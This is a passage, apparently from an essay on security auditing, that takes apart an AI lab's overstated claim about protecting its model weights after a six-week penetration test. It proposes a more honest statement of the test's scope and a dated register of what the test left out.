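| "attacked Tarnbrook for six weeks" | The contract and the testers' logs | Four exclusions; one of three real copies of the weights in scope |
| "could not obtain our model weights" | The testers found no way into the internal network | They never reached the approval check or the limits on outgoing data |
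| "confirms our SL3 security" | None | The test included no insider and no physical entry, and was far too short |

Removing the unsupported parts, and adding the dates and result to the earlier summary of the scope, produces a duller but defensible statement:

> From 24 August to 2 October 2026, four outside testers looked for a way into our internal network from the internet. They found four flaws, which we have fixed. They did not get in, so they never tested our approval checks for access to the weights or our limits on outgoing data. We did not let them deceive staff, enter buildings, or attack our live clusters or our cloud provider, so the result does not cover those routes.

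The dates matter because Tarnbrook will keep changing its systems. They also make the statement easier to check because, as Herley points out, nobody can refute a prediction that something will happen unless it has a time limit.

Tarnbrook should also keep a register of what it left out. RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes a risk register, so the exclusions can go there. The version below splits each of the second and third exclusions in two, because the reason for leaving out a data centre doesn't apply to an office, and a training run is more fragile than a serving cluster.

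| Exclusion | Reason | Substitute evidence | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | Staff have not consented; no record that anyone asked them | Researcher's laptop for two testers; ten help-desk calls with consent (both planned) | 30 November 2026 |
| Entering the office | No permission from the landlord; no record of a request | Daytime entry test (planned) | 31 December 2026 |
| Entering data centres | The provider controls access | Provider's SOC 2 report (requested); site visit (planned) | 31 March 2027 |
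| Live serving cluster | Danger to customers' service | Read-only check of permissions and exits; dummy weight file in the real store (both planned) | 31 January 2027 |
| Live training cluster | Danger to the current run | Read-only check (planned) | Next gap between runs, or 31 March 2027 if sooner |
| Provider's infrastructure | The provider has not agreed to a test | Provider's SOC 2 report and test summary (requested); attack on a purchased server (planned) | 30 June 2027, before the contract is due for renewal |

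Almost everything in the third column is still planned, so it does not yet count as evidence. Tarnbrook should mark an item as done only when someone can produce the result, and should record bad results as well as good ones. If the help desk resets a login for three of the ten callers, the register should still show that result after the staff have had more training.

Each row also needs a named owner with the authority to lift the exclusion or renew it with a fresh reason. "Staff have not consented" is a fair reason in October 2026. If that reason is still listed a year later and nobody has asked the staff, the real reason is probably something else.

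Some events should trigger an earlier review. If Tarnbrook moves its weights to a new data centre, the provider's old audit report may not cover the new building. If the provider has a break-in, Tarnbrook can't wait until June to ask what the intruder could reach.
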